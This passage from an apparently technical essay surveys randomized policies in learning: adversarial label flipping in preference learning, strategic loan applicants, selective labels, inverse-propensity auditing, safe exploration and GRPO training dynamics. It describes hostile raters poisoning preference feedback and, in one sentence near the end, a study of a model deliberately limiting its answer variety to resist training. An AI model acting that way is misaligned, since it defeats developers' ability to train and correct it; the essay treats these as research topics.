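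RCDB does not randomize. Step 3 picks a maximum, so the history and the prompt determine the pair, except when there are ties. An adversary could compute the pair in advance, but it sees the pair before setting the feedback anyway. Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for all algorithms, including randomized ones, so randomizing could improve the worst case by at most a logarithmic factor.

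RCDB's weak point is that the operator has to set the number of flips to tolerate. The regret bound holds with this limit in place of C as long as the true number stays below it, but beyond the limit the regret may grow in proportion to T. A limit of √T barely raises the bound, but it allows only 1,000 flips in a million comparisons, or 0.1% of the labels. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that no algorithm can tolerate many more flips without giving up near-optimal regret when no labels are flipped. The algorithms that adapted to an unknown C in the previous setting could only do so because the adversary didn't see the draw.

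In simulations with 32 possible answers and five features, Di and colleagues let an adversary flip 45 of 2,000 labels in four ways:

- **Greedy:** it flips the first 45 labels.
- **Random:** it flips labels at random until the budget runs out.
- **Adversarial:** it flips a label only if the truly better answer won. Honest raters sometimes prefer the worse answer, and flipping those labels would help the learner.
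- **Misleading:** it picks an inferior answer and makes it win every comparison.

RCDB had lower regret than three other algorithms under the greedy and random attacks. The adversarial attack raised regret considerably, though RCDB still performed well. The misleading attack harmed an algorithm called CoLSTIM the most. MaxPairUCB, one of the three other algorithms, picks pairs by the same rule as RCDB but weights all labels equally, so RCDB's advantage over it supports capping the weight of unfamiliar comparisons. In a further test with 20 to 200 greedy flips, regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of flips, as the theory predicts. The data were synthetic and fitted the model exactly, and RCDB was given the number of flips.

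### When people respond to a published draw

Loan applicants change what they can in their applications, for example by opening another credit card, because they want a loan and not because they want the lender to fail. Theorists call this strategic classification. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) study a lender that sees only the altered application and faces an adversary that decides who applies next. They find that a randomizing lender should hide its random draw from the adversary but reveal it to the applicant.

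Suppose, for example, that there are ten certificates. An applicant without one can obtain any one of them, and an applicant who holds one can leave it out of the file. The lender has ten candidate rules, each accepting only people with a different certificate. The lender picks a rule at random, with equal chances, after the adversary has chosen the applicant.

If the lender hides the draw, each certificate gives an applicant a 10% chance of acceptance. The adversary sends creditworthy people who have no certificate. Each of them obtains one and has a 90% chance of being refused. If the lender had instead published any one of the ten rules, that rule would have accepted them all.

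If the lender publishes the draw, creditworthy applicants obtain the right certificate and always get their loans. The adversary can instead send people who aren't creditworthy and hold one certificate, but it has to choose them before the draw, so each has only a 10% chance of getting a loan.

A lender that hides its draw errs at least half the time on average, whatever probabilities it uses. If some file has at least an even chance of acceptance, the adversary sends someone who isn't creditworthy and who has that file or can produce it. If no file does, the adversary sends a creditworthy applicant without a certificate. At most one of the ten rules errs on each of these applicants, so the best rule errs on at most a tenth of them. Over 10,000 applications, the lender makes at least 5,000 errors on average and the best rule makes at most 1,000.

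That calculation assumes changing a file costs nothing. Ahmadi and colleagues prove a similar result for costly changes, with an error rate of at least a quarter. The adversary can make a deterministic lender wrong about every applicant, which is worse than either result.

The secrecy in this argument depends on different people making the two choices. If a fraud ring can read the day's rule before deciding which of its members should apply, it is an adversary that sees the draw, and randomizing no longer protects the lender. If the lender instead drew a rule after each application arrived, the applicant could respond to the draw only if the lender then allowed revisions to the file. In the previous section's replay scheme, by contrast, the operator disclosed its seed only after making the decisions.

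### How much the published draw is worth

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, give a simple algorithm, Uniform-Mix, for the case in which one of n candidate rules is always right. The lender starts with all n rules and sets p = √(ln n / T). For each applicant:

1. With probability p it announces that it will accept everyone. Nobody then has a reason to alter a file, so the lender sees the true one and can discard every rule that would have misjudged this applicant.
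2. Otherwise it draws one of the remaining rules, with equal chances, and publishes it.

Suppose a share δ of the remaining rules would misjudge the next applicant. A rule drawn at random then errs with probability δ, while accepting everyone would eliminate the same share δ of the rules. The adversary therefore can't send an applicant who is likely to cause an error without risking a large loss of candidate rules. The expected number of errors is at most

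pT + ((1 − p)/p) × ln n

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 applicants, p is about 0.026. The lender accepts everyone about 263 times and makes at most 256 further errors on average, or 519 in total. A deterministic lender that publishes one rule until it fails and then moves on to the next could make 999 errors. But Uniform-Mix's bound grows with the number of applicants, so after about 37,000 applicants the deterministic lender has the better guarantee.

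Hutton and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. In their hardest example, the adversary secretly picks one certificate and keeps sending an uncreditworthy applicant who can obtain every certificate except that one. The lender refuses this applicant only if its rule requires the missing certificate. Under any other rule, the lender accepts the applicant and sees only the certificate it asked for, so it can discard just that one rule. A lender that picks rules at random still makes about n/2 errors on average, because almost every rule it might pick is wrong.

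Accepting everyone would reveal the applicant's true file and settle the matter at once. The adversary prevents this by watching the probability that the lender accepts everyone. If that probability is above roughly 1/√T, the adversary sends a different uncreditworthy applicant, whom every candidate rule classifies correctly, so the lender risks an error without learning anything. Every lender, randomized or not, makes a number of errors of order n or √T, whichever is smaller. With 100 rules and more than about 10,000 applicants, randomizing reduces errors by at most a constant factor.

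For general classes, let L be the Littlestone dimension and Δ the largest number of files that any applicant can switch to. Once T exceeds LΔ², every learner makes on the order of LΔ errors on the hardest problems. The best known deterministic algorithm makes at most on the order of LΔ log Δ errors, so over long horizons randomizing can reduce worst-case errors by no more than a logarithmic factor.

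Easier problems can still show a large gap at any horizon. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) returns to the certificate example and assumes that one rule is always right. With 100 certificates, a deterministic lender can make 99 errors, while one that publishes a rule drawn at random from those remaining makes at most about 4.2 on average. The game with 100 numbers has the same figures for the same reason. Each applicant the adversary can send to force an error without giving away the right rule defeats only one of the rules.

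If no rule is always right, randomizing has a clear advantage even in the worst case. The adversary in the certificate example can make a deterministic lender wrong about every applicant, so the lender's regret grows in proportion to T. Hutton and colleagues give a randomized algorithm with regret of order √(T ln n), the same rate as when nobody alters a file. For 1,000 rules and a million applicants, that is about 2,600, leaving out constants, compared with about 67,000 for the earlier bound.

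The improvement is possible because the lender also learns from refusals. Applicants alter their files only if doing so gets them accepted, so a refused applicant's file must be the true one. The lender can therefore evaluate all the rules on that file without having to accept everyone.

All these results assume that the lender knows which changes applicants can make and finds out whether each applicant was creditworthy. Real lenders rarely find this out about applicants they refuse.

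### Raters who see the answer first

A human rater who reads a language model's answer before scoring it has no more power than an adversary that sets the feedback before the answer is drawn, as long as we count the corruption correctly. If the rater scores one answer at a time, there is already a score they would give each possible answer before the model draws one. We can treat this list of scores as feedback fixed in advance. This works for honest raters, biased raters, and raters who mark down any answer that mentions a rival's product.

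This argument decides which of the theorems still hold:

| Result | Does it hold for raters who see the answer first? |
|---|---|
| Exponential weights with bandit feedback | Yes, but success means high scores from these raters, honest or not |
| Gupta and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues | Yes, if C covers every answer that a hostile rater scores |
| Filmus and colleagues' randomized bound | No, if the rater can say "wrong" to every label |
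| Di and colleagues | Yes, if scores fit the model and C has a known limit |
| Ahmadi and colleagues, Hutton and colleagues | No, because raters aren't applying for anything |

The bound of Filmus and colleagues fails because it assumes that each input has a single correct label, fixed before the draw. A rater who would say "wrong" to every label violates this assumption, because no correct label could produce those responses. In the routing example, such a rater could reject the right department whenever the system named it and claim the message was junk.

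For corrupted bandits, how C is counted makes a large difference. Suppose a hostile rater scores 5,000 answers, is ready to lie about one kind of answer whenever it comes up, and ends up giving 50 false scores. The dilution results hold with C = 5,000, not C = 50, because the rater was prepared to lie each time. The results also require the operator to assign the answers. If users can choose what to rate, as with a thumbs-down button on a public chatbot, a hostile user can read thousands of answers and rate only those worth lying about, and the operator can't know how many to count.

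Di and colleagues' bound counts only the labels that the adversary flips, so it suits raters better, but it is most useful when the number of flips stays small as the data grow. Over 100,000 comparisons, the corruption term exceeds the ordinary one after about 316 flips. If 1% of labels come from hostile raters who flip all of them, there are 1,000 flips, about three times that threshold. Over ten million comparisons from the same pool of raters, there are 100,000 flips, about 32 times the threshold for that many comparisons. Collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem, because the regret from a fixed share of hostile raters grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

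The operator can still randomize which rater judges each comparison, since raters don't control this. With random assignment, if one rater in 100 is hostile, an attacker who wants to reverse the verdict on a particular prompt has a 1% chance of judging it. If three randomly chosen raters judge each comparison and the majority decides, hostile raters get the two places they need about 0.03% of the time, but the operator pays for three times as many labels.

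## Learning about decisions that were not taken

Even without an adversary, a policy's own decisions can prevent it from getting the feedback it needs to learn. This happens when feedback is one-sided, meaning that the outcome is seen only after some decisions and not others. One-sided feedback is common in decisions about people. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail, for example, doesn't learn how that person would have behaved on release. Researchers who study lending, bail and hiring call this the selective labels problem.

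### How a cutoff hides its own mistakes

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies a lender that earns 1 − c when a borrower repays, loses c when a borrower defaults, and gets nothing when it refuses a loan. With c = 0.7, lending makes money on average only if the applicant's chance of repaying is above 70%. If the lender knew every applicant's chance, a deterministic cutoff at 70% would be optimal. But a real lender has to estimate these chances from the loans it has already made.

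To see how much the first cutoff matters, they simulated a new bank using data on US credit scores, which ran from 300 to 820. For each starting cutoff between 500 and 800, they drew 10,000 scores, gave the bank the repayment records of the people above the cutoff, and fitted a standard statistical model to those records. The bank then lent to everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was above 70%. Lenient starting cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal decisions, but cutoffs of 650 or more led to essentially useless ones. More data didn't help, because none of it came from people below the cutoff.

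Retraining may not help either. Suppose a bank refuses all self-employed applicants, although 85% of them would repay, and its model makes no errors on anyone else. A learning algorithm that updates the model only in response to observed errors will not change it. Kilbertus and colleagues call an update non-exploring if it never leads the bank to approve a kind of applicant it used to refuse. They prove that if the bank starts out too strict and each update is non-exploring with probability at least 99.9%, the chance that the bank has reached the best policy after 100 updates is at most about 10%.

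The bank can solve this problem with an "exploring policy", which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. With enough data from any such policy, the bank can get as close to the best policy as it likes. Approving every hundredth applicant it would otherwise refuse would also work, without random draws. Similarly, Chase and Mehalel's deterministic filter eventually delivers a message of a kind it has been discarding.

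Kilbertus and colleagues compared deterministic cutoffs with two exploratory policies over 200 rounds of decisions. One raises the probability of approval smoothly with the applicant's score. The other approves every applicant who scores above the cutoff and randomizes only among the rest, so randomizing never denies a loan to someone the cutoff would have approved.

- In the first simulation, with about 33,000 applicants per round, the exploring policies found the right cutoff. The deterministic policy got stuck above it, even though the chance of repaying rose steadily with the score.
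- In the second, good applicants fell into two separate ranges of scores. The deterministic policy settled on a cutoff of about 5, got no data on anyone below about 4, and never discovered the lower range.
- The third used records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, to simulate 4,096 parole decisions per round. The deterministic policy did slightly better at first, but after round 100 the exploring policies were ahead in total, even counting what they had lost by exploring. They also released white and other offenders at more similar rates.

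The Florida result is weaker than it looks, because the records probably suffer from selective labels themselves, as Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge.

A lender that never explores may also fail to notice that anything is wrong. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that tested its model on past clients. The test predicted that 1.4% of the people it approved would default, but the figure among new applicants was 21%. The paper also used data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved some loans at random. Estimates from ordinary clients differed from the true default rate among approved applicants by about 3.6 percentage points. Giving more weight to clients who resembled the refused applicants reduced the error only to 3.2 points, because weighting cannot replace data on people the lender never approves.

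A method that assigns refused applicants provisional outcomes, based on an existing model's scores, reduced the error to 1.3 points. This suggests that a lender can partly make up for missing data with good guesses. But Kozodoi and colleagues could tell the guesses were good only because Monedo had made the random loans.

### When to stop exploring

Exploring costs money, and its value falls as the lender learns. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out the best trade-off for a simple case in which all applicants look alike and the lender must learn what share of them repay. The lender discounts future gains. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a gain from the next applicant counts 1% less than the same gain from the current one.

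Suppose lending pays only if more than 80% of borrowers repay, and so far three of four have. The next loan loses 0.05 on average. But if that borrower and the one after both repay, the record becomes five out of six, or 83%, and lending to everyone from then on is worth about 3.3. The lender can therefore expect to gain about 1.9 by lending to these two borrowers, stopping if either defaults, and lending to everyone if both repay. If 300 of 400 borrowers had repaid, the estimate would still be 75%, but the lender should refuse the next loan because the true rate is very unlikely to be above 80%.

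Wei proves that the best policy is always a deterministic cutoff that starts out lenient and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. Once the lender stops lending, it gets no more data and never resumes, so an unlucky run of early defaults can permanently shut out a group of good borrowers. A lender that discounts the future accepts this risk because avoiding it would cost more than it is worth to the lender, though applicants might think it worth avoiding. The lender also gives early applicants a benefit of the doubt that it denies to identical later ones.

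A lender that cares only about its average result over an unlimited future, however, should keep some chance of approval whatever the record so far, because any temporary loss from learning becomes negligible. Wei's result doesn't determine how large that chance should be, and always approving satisfies it too. So neither result shows that the lender has to randomize, but they show that its reasons to stop exploring depend on how much it discounts the future.

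### Estimating how another policy would have done

An overseer often wants to know what would have happened under a different policy. If the existing policy randomizes and logs the probabilities it used, the overseer can estimate this without trying the other policy on anyone.

Write μ(a|x) for the probability with which the existing policy takes action a in case x, π(a|x) for the probability under the new policy, and r for the result. The inverse-propensity estimate of the new policy's average result over n logged cases is

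(1/n) × Σ [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × r

To see why this works, take a single case. The existing policy takes each action with probability μ(a|x), so the expected value of the term for that case is

Σ μ(a|x) × [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × r(x, a) = Σ π(a|x) × r(x, a)

where the sums run over the actions. The right-hand side is the average result the new policy would have had. The propensities cancel, so the estimate is right on average even if the existing policy is a poor one.

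Suppose 2,000 people apply to a bank with scores just below its cutoff. The bank approves a random 5% of them, or 100 people, and 80 repay. A repaid loan earns 0.3 and a default loses 0.7, so these loans earn 80 × 0.3 − 20 × 0.7 = 10. An auditor wants to estimate what the bank would have earned by approving all 2,000. The auditor gives each approved loan a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and each refusal a weight of zero, because a policy of approving everyone would never refuse. The estimated total is 20 × 10 = 200.

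The estimate is noisy because it is based on 100 loans. The table shows the standard error for different exploration rates, assuming that 80% of the applicants would repay.

| Chance of approval | Trial loans, on average | Weight of each | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 2 | 200 ± 26 |
| 5% | 100 | 20 | 200 ± 82 |
| 1% | 20 | 100 | 200 ± 184 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 | 200 ± 583 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | none |

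With 5% exploration, the auditor can be fairly confident that the lenient policy would make money, but with 1%, a loss is still quite plausible. With no exploration, the formula divides by zero, and collecting more data doesn't help. Analysts sometimes cap the weights to reduce noise, but this biases the result. A cap of 10 would halve the estimate in the example to 100.

The auditor can use the same log to evaluate a policy that nobody had thought of when the bank made the loans, such as approving only applicants who have held a job for two years. The auditor can also use it to compare how often refused applicants from different districts would have repaid.

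The pre-trial risk assessment that judges use in Dane County, Wisconsin, adds up points for things like age and past convictions, and flags a defendant as at risk of violent crime if the total reaches four. The designers published the points so that everybody could see how the system works. But every defendant with four points gets a flag, so the data can't show what would happen if the threshold were five. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) analyzes 1,891 cases from a trial that randomized whether the judge saw the assessment. The trial didn't randomize the assessment itself, so inverse-propensity weighting wasn't possible.

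They worked out the range of outcomes that the data allowed and looked for the rule that did best in the worst case. They could justify flagging fewer people if they did not weight a new violent crime too heavily, but their method fell back on the existing rule if they weighted it very heavily. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the overall recommendation on whether to require cash bail. I find this a strong argument for some randomness in such systems, since the county made the rule transparent and then could not tell whether a better one existed.

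Human decisions sometimes vary enough that an analyst can estimate propensities afterwards, but this is less reliable than logging random draws. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a judge may act on information that isn't in the record, and then the data generally give only a range of possible answers. Logged random draws avoid this problem because the operator knows the propensities and the draw doesn't depend on anything missing from the record.

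At least one lender has explored at about the rate in the example. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a Nigerian app that automatically approved a random 4% of new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020, whatever their credit score. It limited first loans to between about $2.75 and $35.75, so each mistake lost little money. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) recommends similar limits. Under its method, the lender sets how far below the cutoff it explores and how often, and can offer very small loans as a test.

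The most recent estimate of the cost of randomizing comes from a debt collection simulation in *JUBILEE* (2026). Raising the share of randomized decisions from zero to 8% over nine months lowered the policy's score by 0.49% in one simulated world and 0.57% in another, or roughly $1.50 per decision. The comparison doesn't cover the effect on cash from full settlements. I expect the cost in lending to be similarly small if the trial loans are close to the cutoff and much larger if they aren't.

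Randomizing can therefore make a policy's effects easier to audit while making its individual decisions harder to predict. Neither an applicant just below the cutoff nor the bank's regulator can know in advance what the bank will decide, but the regulator can estimate whether the cutoff is in the right place. A deterministic cutoff makes decisions predictable but prevents anyone from checking where the cutoff should be. If the operator of a randomized policy logs its random seed, an auditor can still replay any individual decision afterwards.

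### Inferring goals from choices

An overseer may also want to know what a system is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, and randomness can help here too. A deterministic policy shows which action the agent prefers in each situation, but not how strongly. If an agent always takes the motorway, for example, that route might save it an hour or only a second. Its choices are even consistent with a reward that is the same for every action, because every action would then be optimal.

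Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximize their reward plus a bonus for policy entropy, with a weight λ on the bonus. Such an agent takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often. If Q(a) is the total value of taking action a now and acting well afterwards, then

Q(a) − Q(b) = λ × ln(π(a) / π(b))

With λ = 1, an agent that takes the motorway 90% of the time values it about 2.2 more than the other road, while one that takes it 51% of the time values it only 0.04 more. If both agents were deterministic, they would always take the motorway, and their choices would not reveal this difference.

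These differences include everything the agent expects to gain later, so they don't reveal its immediate rewards. A robot that goes to a charging station may value the charging, or only what it can do with a full battery. With ten situations and four actions in each, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy provides only 30 independent numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by watching the agent under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats the reward as only partly identifiable from a single environment.

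The method also depends on why the policy randomizes. If a bank approves every applicant below its cutoff with the same 5% probability, an observer can't infer from that rate how strongly the bank prefers to refuse a particular applicant. The observer must know the value of λ and that the system randomizes in the way the formula assumes. An observer who assumes λ = 1 when it is 2 will estimate every difference at half its true size. The result is therefore more useful for systems whose training the overseer controls than for an unfamiliar system that might choose its probabilities to mislead.

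### When the inputs vary enough

A policy may not need to explore deliberately if the cases it sees are varied. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies a greedy policy, which always takes the action that currently looks best. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments whose effects depend on a patient's characteristics. If patients differ enough, each treatment will look better for some of them, and the doctor will learn about both without giving any patient the treatment that looks worse for them.

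Bastani and colleagues' condition, covariate diversity, requires the patients who get each treatment to vary in every relevant respect, whatever the doctor currently believes. If it holds, and there are two treatments whose results are weighted sums of the patient's characteristics, the greedy policy's regret grows as slowly as that of the best exploring algorithms. They also cite a later test on 524 datasets, in which the greedy policy beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400.

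A greedy policy can learn when the inputs are only slightly random. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018), an adversary chooses the inputs, and each then receives a small random disturbance of size σ. If a single set of weights governs all actions, the greedy policy needs no initial data, and its regret bound over T rounds grows roughly as √T/σ². Halving the disturbance makes the bound four times as large. If each action has its own weights, the policy first needs a few observations of each action. Without the disturbance, the greedy policy has no useful worst-case guarantee.

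This is a good reason not to assume that every deployed system must randomize, but it helps least with selective labels. Covariate diversity fails if the model includes a constant term, because the policy's estimate for an action can then be so low that the action looks worse for everyone. A lender in that position refuses all applicants and gets no data that could correct the estimate. The lender with a starting cutoff of 650 had a milder version of this problem. Its clients varied, but the model it fitted to them was wrong about people with lower scores.

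*Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) found a similar limit in simulated lending. When all borrowers came from one group, new applicants varied enough for a greedy lender to learn without deliberate exploration. With several groups, this variety was insufficient, and two algorithms that deliberately explored ended with lower regret than the greedy lender.

An operator can test whether its inputs vary enough. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, Greedy-First, starts out greedy and switches to an exploring algorithm only if its estimates aren't improving as fast as they should. The operator then has a specific reason for each experiment, which should be easier to explain to the people affected than a permanent 5% rate of experimentation.

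### Randomizing the review instead

Sometimes an overseer can check whether a decision was correct without changing it. A mail provider could ask users to label a random 5% of the messages in their spam folders, then use the labels to correct the filter without delivering any spam to their inboxes. The filter could stay deterministic, and the inverse-propensity formula would work with the probability of review in place of the probability of delivery.

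Insurers have the same choice when they decide which claims to investigate for fraud. They usually pick the most suspicious ones, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) finds that this can teach the model the wrong pattern. If the model overlooks some kind of fraud, nobody investigates claims of that kind and the model never improves. The proposed alternative is to pick claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. In simulations the model then learned the right pattern, though there is no proof yet that it always will.

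I think random review is better than random decisions wherever it works, because the extra work falls mainly on the reviewer. It doesn't work for loans, because a reviewer can reread a refused application but can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid.

### When a mistake can't be undone

If a learner can't recover from a bad choice, even a small rate of exploration may be too high. A system that explores in 5% of a million decisions does so 50,000 times, and if each trial carries a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves more generally that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in any environment has to keep trying everything, so under mild assumptions it eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so.

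The usual regret bounds also become useless, because they grow with the largest possible loss. For bandit feedback with ten actions and a million rounds, the bound is about 9,600 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If a disaster loses a million times as much as an ordinary success gains, the bound rises to nearly ten billion, while the learner can gain at most a million in total.

The learner can randomize a safety check instead of the action. It picks an action, and a person or a simulation evaluates that action before it takes effect, with a probability that rises with the estimated risk. The learner gets its feedback from these checks. Suppose a disaster means a loss of one million, and the operator tolerates an expected loss of at most ten per decision. An action with a one in a million chance of disaster has an expected loss of one, so the learner requests a check 10% of the time. At one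 in 100,000, the expected loss is ten, and the learner always requests a check.

Since the learner never takes an action above that level without a check, its algorithm can treat all larger losses as ten, which keeps the regret bound manageable. But the operator needs risk estimates that are never too low, and if they are much too high, the learner will check almost everything. The approach also needs at least one action that is always safe, such as a chatbot declining to answer. A car at speed has no such action.

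In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the learner ask a mentor what to do. The learner's payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it tries to maximize the product of these payoffs over all rounds. Small risks compound in a product, unlike in a sum, so a 99.9% chance of safety in each of 1,000 rounds gives only a 37% chance of getting through all of them. They prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking forever or face almost certain catastrophe.

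If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the learner can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a version in which the learner acts on its own when a situation resembles those it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. The learner can find out that an action is dangerous without trying it, but it needs a mentor who already knows and can answer in time.

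## Whether a language model's own sampling gives enough feedback

A language model in training usually has no mentor to ask and no separate rule for when to explore. Developers mostly rely on the model's random sampling to produce new answers for raters or programs to score. But training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the answers tend to become less varied.

### What a comparison can reveal

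In preference training, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers often assume that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a reward R and sets

P(the rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a)))

How often raters prefer the better answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. They prefer it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 98% if it is 4. The developer estimates the rewards from many such choices, then trains the model to give high-reward answers more often.

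If the two answers are identical, their rewards are equal, so the rater's choice is a coin flip and the developer learns nothing from it. A model that always gave the same answer to a prompt would produce only identical pairs. A model that gives its most likely answer 95% of the time produces them at least 90% of the time. Long answers rarely match word for word, but the developer still learns nothing if they differ only in ways that raters don't care about.

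Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that very unequal pairs are almost as uninformative. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 6 and 5, and a poor one has a reward of 0. The good answers beat the poor one 99.8% and 99.3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the good answers, the developer would have to compare each of them with the poor one about 4,000 times. If the developer compared the good answers directly, about 35 comparisons would be enough. The model's samples are therefore most useful when they differ but are of similar quality.

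### Groups without a gradient

When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, developers often use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The model samples a group of g answers.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
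4. The trainer makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58.

If all eight answers get the same reward, the average equals that reward and every advantage is zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update. Only other terms, such as a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, can change the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. For k correct answers out of g, the standard deviation is √(k(g − k))/g. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 when the answers split evenly,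 0.33 when one is correct, and zero when all get the same reward.

Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All g answers are correct with probability p^g and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^g. These two events can't both happen, so

P(no reward gradient) = p^g + (1 − p)^g

If the success rate is 1%, the probability that all samples in a group of eight succeed or all fail is 0.99⁸ + 0.01⁸, or about 92%. At a success rate of 50%, it is 2/256, or under 1%.

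| Success rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A deterministic policy has a success rate of either 0 or 1 on every prompt, so GRPO gives it no gradient, however large the group of sampled responses. GRPO therefore needs a policy that randomizes, even though there is no adversary.

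Most groups of sampled answers give no gradient when the model's success rate falls below a threshold that depends on group size. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate this threshold as 8.3% for groups of eight answers, 4.2% for 16 and 2.1% for 32. Doubling the group size roughly halves the threshold, so a model that almost never succeeds needs very large groups.

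Such groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no gradient. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, examined the logs of a training run with groups of eight and found that rewards were all equal in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps, or 59%. The share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% late in the run.

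### When the answers lose their variety

GRPO can reinforce only the correct answers that appear in the model's samples. This makes the approaches that the model already uses often even more likely, while rarer ones may never appear. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, measured the result for Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of mathematics problems. Training raised its accuracy on a single try from 27.8% to 38.3%. But with 128 tries per problem, the trained model solved only 67.8% of the problems at least once, compared with 72.2% for the untrained model.

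Aphale and Liu's June 2026 study shows that extra fine-tuning can greatly reduce how well a model later performs during GRPO. They fine-tuned a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on worked solutions and saved five versions, the first after one pass through the data and the last after 5.8. They then trained each version with GRPO in the same way. Before GRPO, the most fine-tuned version was the most accurate, with 18.7% of its answers correct, compared with 15.1% for the least fine-tuned version, but its policy entropy was only about half as high. During GRPO, the least fine-tuned version peaked at solving 80.6% of the test problems within ten tries, while the most fine-tuned version peaked at 48.1%.

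At the worst point, after 200 steps of GRPO, the most fine-tuned version got only 2% of its answers right. By the formula above, 85% of groups of eight would then carry no gradient. Aphale and Liu calculated this share from the average success rate on 40 test problems, not by counting groups in the training data. The true share for those problems may have been higher, because an average hides differences between problems. If the model always solved two problems in 100 and never solved the rest, its average would also be 2%, but no group would carry a gradient.

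Before GRPO, all five versions could solve about 90% of the test problems within 64 tries. This is the main evidence that the 2% success rate wasn't due to the problems being too hard. So the most fine-tuned version could write correct programs, but it stopped producing them when sampled. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with success rates between 35% and 41%. At those rates, at most about 3% of groups lack a gradient. All four of its versions improved slightly.

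The size of the effect is less certain. In a separate evaluation with 128 answers per problem, the least fine-tuned Qwen version solved 59.7% of the problems within ten tries after GRPO, and the most fine-tuned one solved 55.3%. All five Qwen versions, including the least fine-tuned, did worse in that evaluation after GRPO than before it.

Raising entropy alone doesn't solve the problem. Aphale and Liu tried label smoothing, which trains the model to give every token in its vocabulary a little probability. This made the output of the most fine-tuned version more varied, but the peak success rate with ten tries fell from 52.7% to 21.4% in the run they compared. The added probability went to all tokens alike, including ones that made no sense in the program. A penalty for departing from the starting model also failed, with a peak of 46.1%, though they tested only one strength.

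Training can even fail while entropy is rising. In the runs in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), entropy increased sharply when the reward began to collapse. Suppressing updates that would have raised entropy a lot made training more stable, while suppressing updates that would have lowered it a lot hastened the collapse.

Falling entropy is also normal when a model has found a method that works. *Long-MDR* (2026), which describes how research agents were trained, therefore treats falling entropy as a problem only if it continues after the reward has stopped improving. In that case, the trainer returns to the last version saved before the collapse and resumes with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus.

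A model might also deliberately limit the variety of its answers to resist training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) investigates this possibility.

### Prompts that are too easy or too hard

Answers in a group can get equal rewards even if they are very different. Eight wrong answers with the same mistake suggest that the model needs more variety, while eight with different mistakes suggest that the problem is too hard for it. In the second case, sampling more widely may only produce more kinds of mistake. An operator can often tell these cases apart by reading the answers, or by drawing a few hundred more to see whether any are correct.

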